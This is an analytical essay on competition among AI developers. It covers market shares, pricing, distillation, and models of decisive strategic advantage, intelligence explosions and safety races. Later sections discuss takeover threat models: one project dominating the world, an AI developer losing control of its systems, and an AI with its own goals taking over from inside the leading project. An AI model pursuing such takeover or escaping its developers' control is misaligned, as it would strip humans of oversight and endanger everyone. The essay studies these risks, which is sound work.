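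A small advantage in price or test scores doesn't win the whole market. Many businesses will pay ten times as much for a model that scores no higher than its rivals. They may value its reliability or security, or they may have built their software around it.

Most firms in the study concentrated their use on one model. A growing number had begun to use several, but Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation rather than lasting reliance on more than one. Each firm's choice of a main model is therefore close to all-or-nothing. The market can still be divided because different firms choose different models, much as advertisers with different customers win different auctions.

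A few of these choices involve a lot of money. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At its October run rate, that share would average about $4 billion a year from each. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract.

Estimates of each company's share of business use are less reliable than the revenue figures. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, but doesn't name its source. In 2023, when GPT-4 led the index for most of the year, OpenAI had 50%. If these figures are right, OpenAI didn't win most of the business market even with the longest lead on record, and two years later it had lost half its share.

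### What could concentrate the market

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models.

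A growing market should weaken this advantage, unless companies respond by spending more on each model, as John Sutton observed in other industries. AI companies have done so on a large scale. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion.

Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, so its computing bill was roughly $10 billion. A company with a tenth of Anthropic's sales couldn't pay that bill out of revenue and would have to persuade investors to cover the rest. Anthropic had to do this in 2025, when its operating loss of $8.06 billion was much larger than its revenue.

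Access to chips gives some companies another advantage. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, partly because its export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that this gives American companies a lead of about seven months. That is a short lead for a tenfold advantage in computing power, though Transformer argues that it could matter a great deal if models have military uses.

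A company with more users collects more data, which it can use to improve its models and attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this feedback at different strengths. When the feedback is weak, several companies share the market, and when it is strong enough, one takes the whole market. The simulation doesn't measure how much real AI companies learn from their users. In the Google case, the court had evidence that clicks improve search results. The changes in the AI ranking suggest that data from users hasn't yet protected a leader in the same way.

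Companies can also reach customers through their existing products. Google can offer Gemini to users of its search engine and phones, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in April 2026. Anthropic had nothing comparable but still overtook OpenAI in revenue, partly by selling through other companies. Businesses can buy its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A large consumer audience may matter more for advertising and subscriptions than for sales to businesses.

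### How rivals catch up

Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Their organisation, Epoch AI, had estimated an average of three months in October 2025. The lag varies by model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached a level of performance that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

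Catching up with an old model takes much less computing power than building it did. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released V4 Pro in April 2026. It scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

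Followers save money because they already know what is possible and can read much of the research. They can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. AI companies try to prevent this. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* on "massive fraudulent distillation" and on a flaw that OpenAI had fixed in its service for developers.

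Distillation works best for a company that is behind, since it requires a better model to copy. It can keep followers within a few months of the frontier without helping them pass the leaders. If the leaders kept their best models to themselves or blocked distillation, followers might fall further behind.

Imitation also pushes prices down. The cost of models as capable as GPT-4 fell by around 90% in their first 16 months on the market, according to *How should AI be priced?* from the Toulouse School of Economics. Demirer and colleagues estimate in the newer version of their study that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

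Customers have used much of this saving to buy better models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The average price paid per token stayed fairly flat, according to a talk by Fradkin described in Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. A company therefore can't rely for long on last year's model, because customers will either buy a better model or get an equivalent one for much less.

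The leading companies compete on price too. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic cut the price of its flagship model from $10 to $8 per million tokens a customer sends, and from $50 to $40 per million tokens the model writes. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Carbon from December.

Two models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to use, because one may need far more tokens to finish a job. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its model beat Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, so this is weak evidence about costs in general.

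Price cuts don't seem to bring in much extra revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning a 10% cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. They call this estimate preliminary, and customers may respond more strongly once they have adapted their software.

### Chips, clouds and applications

AI companies depend on suppliers in markets where share is split differently than in their own. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) separates the industry into layers, including capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another paper on the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that broad measures of concentration may not correspond to any real market. Even in a well-defined market, a company may have won a high share by being the most efficient.

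The market for chips is much more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia dominates it, although large buyers have some alternatives. Anthropic, for example, uses chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for all three designers, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

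A few very large cloud computing companies compete for AI developers' business. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

Google therefore competes with Anthropic, rents computers to it and owns part of it. If Anthropic took customers from Gemini, Google would get some of the money back, so the winner's advantage (W) is lower for Google than for a company that only sells models. The arrangement also gives Google influence over a rival that might one day want to end it.

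Much of what AI companies spend competing with each other goes to chipmakers and cloud companies. A close contest between developers could therefore be very profitable for a chipmaker with few rivals, while the developers might keep little of the prize, however large the market became.

The market for applications, such as programs that help lawyers search documents, may divide differently again. A company that sells such a program can replace the model inside it without customers noticing, but customers may find the program itself hard to leave once it holds their records and their staff are used to it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their own applications, including the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, which could make their customers less willing to switch models.

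In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong reports a claim by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, that the money goes to companies that can build useful systems around a customer's own data. DeLong himself argues that if the top model's edge on Epoch's index has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market for models is no longer winner-take-all. The edge has clearly shrunk, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would change the percentages without changing the models.

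### What the divided market shows

OpenAI and Anthropic split their combined revenue roughly 40 to 60 in the autumn of 2026. This looks fairly proportionate, but even a very decisive contest can divide the market this way when the leading models are almost equally good. A lead of 51 to 49 with decisiveness (m) of 10 gives the same split as a lead of 60 to 40 with m = 1, so the revenue split doesn't prove that m is low.

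Two pieces of evidence suggest that small leads in general capability aren't very decisive. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue while its models scored lower, and customers continued to pay for closed models when open ones with the same scores cost a tenth as much. Customers may respond more strongly to a lead within a single use. In The Tech Portal's figures, Anthropic had 42% of coding use but 32% of business use overall, as one would expect if programmers preferred its models and other customers cared less.

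Nobody has seen how customers would respond to a very large lead in the current market. GPT-4 had the largest lead so far, but few businesses were buying AI then. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026, so more than 70% of the August total was new. An early lead matters little when most of the spending is still to come. It may matter more once growth slows and companies can gain customers only by taking them from rivals.

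Investors have also kept the market more competitive than sales alone would. Anthropic spent almost three dollars for every dollar it earned in 2025, which it could do because investors expected it to become a much larger business. Investors funded subsidised fares at competing ride-hailing companies for the same reason. If investors became unwilling to fund several AI companies at once, some of those companies might have to drop out or merge, even if their models were nearly as good as the leader's.

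A developer can also have a lead that doesn't show in its revenue or public scores, because developers don't sell everything they build. According to Parekh, OpenAI has an unreleased model that outperforms its public ones on the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text. A company that used such a model to speed up its own research could pull ahead of its rivals for months before customers saw any difference.

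## Could a lead in AI become permanent?

Leads among AI developers have been short so far, but people still direct most of the research. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might happen if AI systems took over that work. Each better system would help its developer build the next one sooner, a runaway feedback that researchers call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could challenge it. Bostrom called a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world, if it chose to, a decisive strategic advantage.

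A leader could "take everything" in several senses. A company could win the whole market for AI and still pay taxes and obey court orders. A country could have overwhelming military superiority while its rivals kept their independence. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Bostrom's term applies only if the leader could end its rivals' independence or existence. The winner's advantage (W) would then be close to 1, whereas a country that merely bought its AI from abroad might lose a small part of its income.

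### Six months apart

Suppose Red and Blue improve their AI along the same path, with Blue always six months behind. Each side's level is the amount of research its AI can do. On a steady path, the level doubles every six months. On an accelerating path, it doubles once in the first six months, twice in the next six, then three times, then four.

| Months since Red started | Red and Blue, steady path | Ratio | Red and Blue, accelerating path | Ratio |
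|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 and 4 | 2 | 64 and 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 and 8 | 2 | 1,024 and 64 | 16 |

Red stays six months ahead of Blue throughout. On the steady path, the gap in level grows from 1 to 8, but Red always has twice Blue's level. On the accelerating path, the ratio of Red's level to Blue's grows as well.

On the steady path, Red's chance of winning therefore stays the same under the ratio formula but keeps rising under the difference formula.

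Even on the accelerating path, Red's lead isn't permanent. Blue reaches 1,024 six months after Red does, and if progress stopped at that level, the two would be equal. To stay ahead permanently, Red would have to use its temporary lead to hold Blue back, perhaps by buying the chips Blue needs or by attacking Blue. Otherwise, Red would have to gain some benefit from being ahead that Blue won't get later.

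### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could come to dominate even if AI improves gradually. Supposing that the change would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. Others who expect gradual improvement often conclude that no single project could dominate, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

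He estimates that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be as large an advantage as a 30-year lead was then.

Kokotajlo admits that he isn't a historian, and better technology doesn't always bring control. American forces had far better weapons than the Taliban, but the Taliban were back in power when the last American troops left Afghanistan in 2021.

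One project could get that far ahead because each project can use only the public ideas and its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, Red has 100 secret ones, and each of its twenty rivals has 50. Together, the rivals have ten times as many secrets as Red, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while Red can use 1,100. Red therefore makes slightly faster progress than any of them, and its lead grows.

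Red also has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also noted that investors and parent companies had supported AI projects through years of losses, so a leader might not need to sell its best ideas.

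Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose Red is 100 ideas ahead and Blue gains 100 ideas a year, which puts Blue a year behind. If everyone starts working ten times faster, Blue can gain 100 ideas in about five weeks. Red would then need a lead of 1,000 ideas to stay a year ahead.

He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same happens with the projects if they all keep all their ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks greatly.

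Kokotajlo therefore concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive lead was possible. He expected a company to gain one if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years.

A reader pointed out that the correction also matters less if power depends on the lead in ideas, which can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo agreed that a model built on ideas would probably be better. Either way, a project is most likely to extend its lead if it makes most of its own progress and can keep the results secret. A developer whose AI systems did nearly all its research might meet those conditions much better than today's companies, which learn a great deal from each other.

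### RAND's model of economic feedback

A leader might also pull away because using AI makes it richer, and the money buys more AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this process for two competing economies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when this feedback widens its lead until the follower can't contest it. Sytsma distinguishes this from political or military domination, which would depend on what the leader did with its wealth.

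The model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. It sometimes adds a gap in other capital, such as factories and machinery. Each gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, so zero means equality and each one-unit increase multiplies the leader's advantage by the same factor.

Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both raise the leader's income, some of which pays for more hardware. At the same time, imitation and the spread of knowledge tend to close the gaps. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at the rates

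dx/dt = βz − fx and dz/dt = ρx − gz

Here β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much the use of AI grows as AI improves. The two gaps would close by themselves at rates f and g. If both rates are positive, the follower catches up when f × g is greater than β × ρ, and the leader pulls away when it is smaller.

Suppose f and g are both 0.2, and the leader starts about 10% ahead in both quality and use, which makes its income about 22% higher than the follower's. If β and ρ are both 0.1, its income advantage falls to 3% after 20 years. If they are both 0.3, its income grows to more than four times the follower's over the same period. As in the earlier feedback example, a modest change in the strength of feedback determines whether the lead shrinks or grows.

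If f is negative, a gap in quality widens by itself because better AI speeds up AI research. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, and it is enough for the leader to pull away even if the other feedback is weak.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader by limiting how much AI it can use. But the shortage can also protect its lead, because a richer country can build data centres and chip factories faster than a poorer one. If other capital adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear, but when hardware is plentiful, this delay doesn't affect whether the two sides eventually diverge.

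### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for most of these quantities. The leader had a head start of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the leader's advantage was growing but averaged only about 30% after 20 years.

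A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62% with a two-year head start.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because Sytsma drew f evenly from a range in which more than 60% of the values are negative. That choice alone made most runs diverge. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. Of the others, 80 runs depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two depended on the feedback between quality and use.

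The most extreme value of f comes from a rough calculation. Eth and Davidson estimated that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times faster, and Sytsma used a figure of four. He assumed that half of software progress affects the quality of AI, in the model's broad sense, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives imitation. Nobody has measured how much survives imitation, and a smaller share would make an intelligence explosion much less divisive. There is also no direct evidence for β and ρ, which Sytsma varied from 0 to 1.

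The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. An intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to produce the 100-fold gap, and the other kinds of feedback usually took longer. The follower's attempts to stop the feedback also had very different effects depending on its kind.

Sytsma repeated the runs that had reached the 100-fold gap, but had the follower intervene as soon as the leader became five times as rich. Under the policy he calls denial, the follower slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware. Under containment, the follower kept the leader's AI from spreading, especially in other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented the 100-fold gap within 20 years.

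| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Medium containment | 1% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs. Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began while the gap was small. Without an explosion, strong denial still worked well if it began somewhat late, but weaker versions lost much of their effect.

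Sytsma concludes that a country that is behind may wait too long if it waits for proof. It might also have trouble acting, because a country with a fifth of its rival's income may be unable to restrict that rival's hardware. At present the leader, the United States, is the one restricting chip sales.

The model also assumes that AI can do any work a person can. Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage is still possible without this assumption, but the feedback is weaker while human labour remains important. The model further assumes that the strengths of the feedback stay constant for 20 years and that the follower can't form alliances. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a large size in some of the runs where it otherwise grows without limit. Finally, the model assumes that the AI always does what its operators want, so the leader can't lose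 control of it.

### How far ahead is far enough?

A decisive lead might have to be very large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether AI will reach a level at which it can dominate AI that is only slightly less advanced. A country with very advanced AI could probably defeat countries that had only today's AI, but perhaps not countries one step behind it. The leader might need to be at, say, level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

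Getting that far ahead could be difficult if each improvement takes more work than the last, because followers can copy what leaders had to discover. AI systems might overcome this difficulty by finding better ways to train their successors, but they might not be able to keep doing so, since the easiest improvements may come first.

Rivals can also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only level 5 can stop the most determined operations by powerful states. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3, and doubt that quick fixes could raise them to 4 or 5 within a few months. In the accelerating example above, if Blue stole Red's system after 18 months, Blue's AI level would immediately rise from 8 to 64.

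Stealing Red's system wouldn't always keep Blue level with Red for long. Blue would also need enough chips to run the system and people who can improve it, and the stolen copy would go out of date quickly if Red is progressing fast. Red could use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in its security, but Blue could use AI to break in, and nobody knows which side would benefit more.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

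Software can improve much faster than a country can build weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument by Ding and Dafoe (2023), based on earlier technologies with many uses, that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been slow, so better AI may not speed up weapons production for some time.

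Suppose Red starts making a new drone six months before Blue, and each then makes 1,000 a month. A year after Red starts, it has 12,000 drones and Blue has 6,000. A year later, they have 24,000 and 18,000. Red's advantage shrinks from 2:1 to 4:3, even though Blue is still six months behind.

This objection is weaker if AI gives the leader something that doesn't need mass production, such as much better strategy or a way to disable enemy computers. Slow construction can also preserve an existing lead. According to Sytsma, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, so a country that starts without one can't catch up quickly.

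Nuclear weapons could protect a country that had fallen far behind in everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that no missile could get through. James Fearon, whose work on why states fight is described above, argues that countries could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome.

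To attack a nuclear power safely, the leader would need to destroy or intercept almost every warhead. If Red, the leader, destroyed 95% of Blue's 200 warheads on the ground, ten would remain. If Red's defences then stopped 90% of those, one would still be expected to get through, and it could destroy a city. Red might be far superior militarily by most measures and still not dare to attack. Deterrence therefore makes it much harder to turn a lead in AI into control over a nuclear power, but it doesn't protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor allies with them.

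It could also become less stable. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that feared losing its weapons might be quick to use them in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken.

### What rivals might do

A country that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to act before the leader's advantage became decisive. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider both, and doubt that AI developers could currently defend themselves against either.

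Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rival states use this threat to deter each other from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might delay progress but not stop it for good. As developers find more efficient methods and learn to spread training across many sites, they will depend less on a few large data centres. Better security could also make secret sabotage harder, leaving rivals only the dangerous option of a military attack.

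Followers could instead combine against the leader, as Napoleon's enemies eventually did. If Red had 40% of the world's AI chips and three rivals had 20% each, the three together would have 50% more chips than Red. But they would have to share their best research while keeping it from Red. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than joining a trade embargo, because AI research depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful coalition is in effect another project, which might itself gain a decisive advantage.

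A company faces a more immediate obstacle because the government of the country where it operates can tax it or take it over. In his review, Kokotajlo said he was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, not one that fought the United States. The company would then control the military, so the government's military strength would be no protection against it.

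There might also be no human winner. A decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make staying in control less likely, because developers would have less time to be careful. The speed that could put one developer far ahead could therefore also make it lose control of its own systems. Kokotajlo studied decisive leads partly because an AI system with its own goals might take over from inside the leading project.

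Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of these objections conclusive. Most of them apply more to dominating other countries than to dominating a market. Nuclear weapons don't stop a company from losing customers, and a country can't easily threaten war whenever a foreign competitor releases a better product.

### Evidence of feedback so far

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI systems now do so much of the programming for building AI. Developers have also begun to measure how much of their research is led by AI systems.

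AI can do a large share of a developer's research without producing an equally large gain in speed. If it did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half of it instantly, and the other half might still include slow experiments that more programmers couldn't speed up. This may help explain why Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, despite using its own models heavily.

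Faster research doesn't necessarily favour the leader. If all the main developers have equally good AI assistants, they may all speed up together and stay the same number of months apart. If a follower took longer and longer to match the leader's earlier results, that would be better evidence of a lasting advantage. Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones have changed too little to settle the question, and they exclude unreleased models.

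## How the size of the prize affects speed and safety among AI developers

A developer that expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason to hurry, and it can save time by testing less. If a poorly controlled AI could harm everyone, each developer bears only part of the risk it creates. Rivals who each act sensibly in their own interest could then create a danger that none of them wants.

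### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins, however small its lead.

If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish their AIs. If the winner's AI works as intended, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − W. Armstrong and colleagues call W, the winner's advantage, "enmity".

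Suppose Red's capability is 0.2 higher than Blue's and both know it. If Red chooses safety s, Blue can win only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth about s − 0.2 to Blue, while losing is worth s(1 − W). Red can raise its safety until these are equal, which happens when

s = 0.2 / W

With W = 1, Red's safety is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. With W = 0.5, that chance falls to 60%. If W is 0.2 or less, Red can take every precaution, because Blue would rather lose to a careful rival than win carelessly.

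Teams may also know less than this about each other. The table shows the chance of a disaster in the model when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2.

| Teams and winner's advantage | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, W = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, W = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
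| 5 teams, W = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, W = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two because each team has more rivals to beat and the best team usually has a smaller lead. Sharing more of the benefit with the losers makes the race safer.

More surprisingly, teams can become less safe when they learn their relative positions. Two teams that don't know who is ahead take every precaution, because a small cut in safety would only slightly improve their chances of winning. If they learn that they are almost equal, a small cut decides the race, so each has a reason to make one. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader has less reason to cut safety, but it was already taking every precaution, so the safety lost when teams are close isn't made up when they are far apart.

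This depends on how much capability varies. If it ranges only from 0 to 1, two teams with W = 0.5 face a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when both know everything. A narrower range also makes the race more dangerous in general, because taking risks then matters more than skill. With W = 1 and everything known, the chance of a disaster rises from 42% to 67%.

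### How much a small lead helps

In a real race, the team with the best performance might lose through bad luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for this by using Hirshleifer's difference formula. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case of that formula, in which decisiveness grows without limit and the best performer always wins.

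Suppose Red and Blue are equally capable, know it, and have both chosen safety s. If Red cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by kx/4, where k is the decisiveness parameter in the difference formula. Winning is worth W × s more than losing, so Red gains kxWs/4. Red also wins half the time with an AI that is less safe by x, which costs it x/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

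s = 2 / (kW)

When the winner's advantage W is 1, both sides take every precaution if decisiveness k is 2, but choose a safety level of only 0.1 if k is 20. Safety here depends on the product of k and W, so halving either one doubles safety, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose k is 10 and W is 1. Equally capable rivals each choose a safety of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. If Red's capability is about 1.1 higher than Blue's, Red takes full precautions and still wins 90% of the time. Blue chooses a safety of only 0.11, but it rarely wins, so the chance of disaster is about 9%.

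Learning about a rival can therefore make a race much safer or much more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information about capabilities is usually safer, except when the race is highly decisive. More decisive races are also more dangerous in most of the cases they studied.

The race to build the atomic bomb shows that not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was extremely unlikely, but the United States was in a hurry, partly because it didn't know that Germany was far behind.

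Losers can also cause disasters, for example by releasing an unsafe system after losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when safety depends more on the loser's precautions. The loser is usually the less capable side, which takes fewer precautions to keep up. Each side also has less reason to be careful if its own precautions can't prevent a disaster caused by the other.

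### Who enters the race

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri used an all-pay model to study which teams would enter the race. They concluded that only the most competitive teams will take part, so there will probably never be many. Likewise, in the earlier auction where Red valued the prize at 100 and Blue at 50, a third rival who valued it at 40 would never bid.

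A winner-take-all prize makes each team in the race more reckless but may deter others from entering. It deters fewer teams if they can earn money along the way. Naudé and Dimitri call such earnings an intermediate prize and expect them to raise the chance that somebody reaches the final goal. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from systems that fall well short of that goal. Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AI, which would make winning less valuable, and using government contracts to encourage teams to cooperate.

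### When rivals would choose to pause

The prize has to be compared with the harm a disaster would do. Roussel and colleagues make this comparison in a model of two states that can each race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but remove that risk. It can still win, so pausing in this model is less strict than a ban.

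If Red and Blue are equally capable and both pause, each wins half the time. If Red races while Blue pauses, Red's chance of winning rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−0.15/0.1)) = 82%

The 0.15 is the speed Red gains by being less careful. The 0.1 is the model's measure of technological uncertainty, which works like luck.

Let C be the harm from losing control, measured so that a safe win is worth 1. With W = 1, pausing is worth 0.5 to Red if Blue also pauses. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because Red then wins safely 85% of the time and loses control the other 15%. This is 0.57 if C is 1, so Red should race, and 0.45 if C is 2, so Red should pause. The two choices are equally good when C is about 1.6.

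If Blue is racing, pausing cuts Red's chance of winning to 18% and removes only part of the danger, because Blue might still cause a disaster. Red therefore prefers to pause only if C is above 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible outcomes. In this example, when C is below 1.6, both states race, which they call preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses or races according to which it expects the other to do, so they call this outcome trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call safe harmony.

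The fourth outcome, subversion, can occur when one state is well ahead. Suppose Red would win 90% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. Red has little to gain from racing, so it pauses. Blue races because raising its chance of winning from 10% to 33% is worth the risk.

The next table shows how the thresholds change for equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty | Pausing together is stable if C is above | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
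|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Letting the loser keep 30% of the prize roughly halves the first threshold. Doubling the uncertainty also roughly halves it, and lowers the second threshold much more, because a state has less reason to cut corners when it can't count on winning by doing so.

The 15% risk is the least certain number in this example, because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which experts disagree widely. Their model also has only two states and a single decision, whereas real governments could change course after seeing what their rivals do. Governments will act on the harm they believe is possible, and Roussel and colleagues cite polls, safety summits and new government institutes as evidence that concern is rising. That evidence doesn't show that any government thinks losing control would be worse than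 losing the race.

### How much competition speeds up the race

The economist Li Gan applied similar reasoning to companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three developers during the period after AI can automate the engineering of AI systems but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' future profits.

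The winner gets four times as much as each loser, so W is 0.75. Each company's chance of winning follows the difference formula, with finish dates in place of spending. A one-year head start over two equal rivals gives the leader a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

| Case | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
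| The same race, half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Finishing earlier doesn't help a company win | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed limit, chosen to maximise total profits | 69 months | 6% |

A company is willing to slow down by another month if this removes enough danger. Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly risk over the whole period. With N companies, the reduction needed is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

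where r is the cost of waiting a month for future profits, κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the decisiveness of the race, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half. The three racing companies therefore need a reduction of 8.25 percentage points before they accept a month's delay. Under a common rule, 0.25 points is enough.

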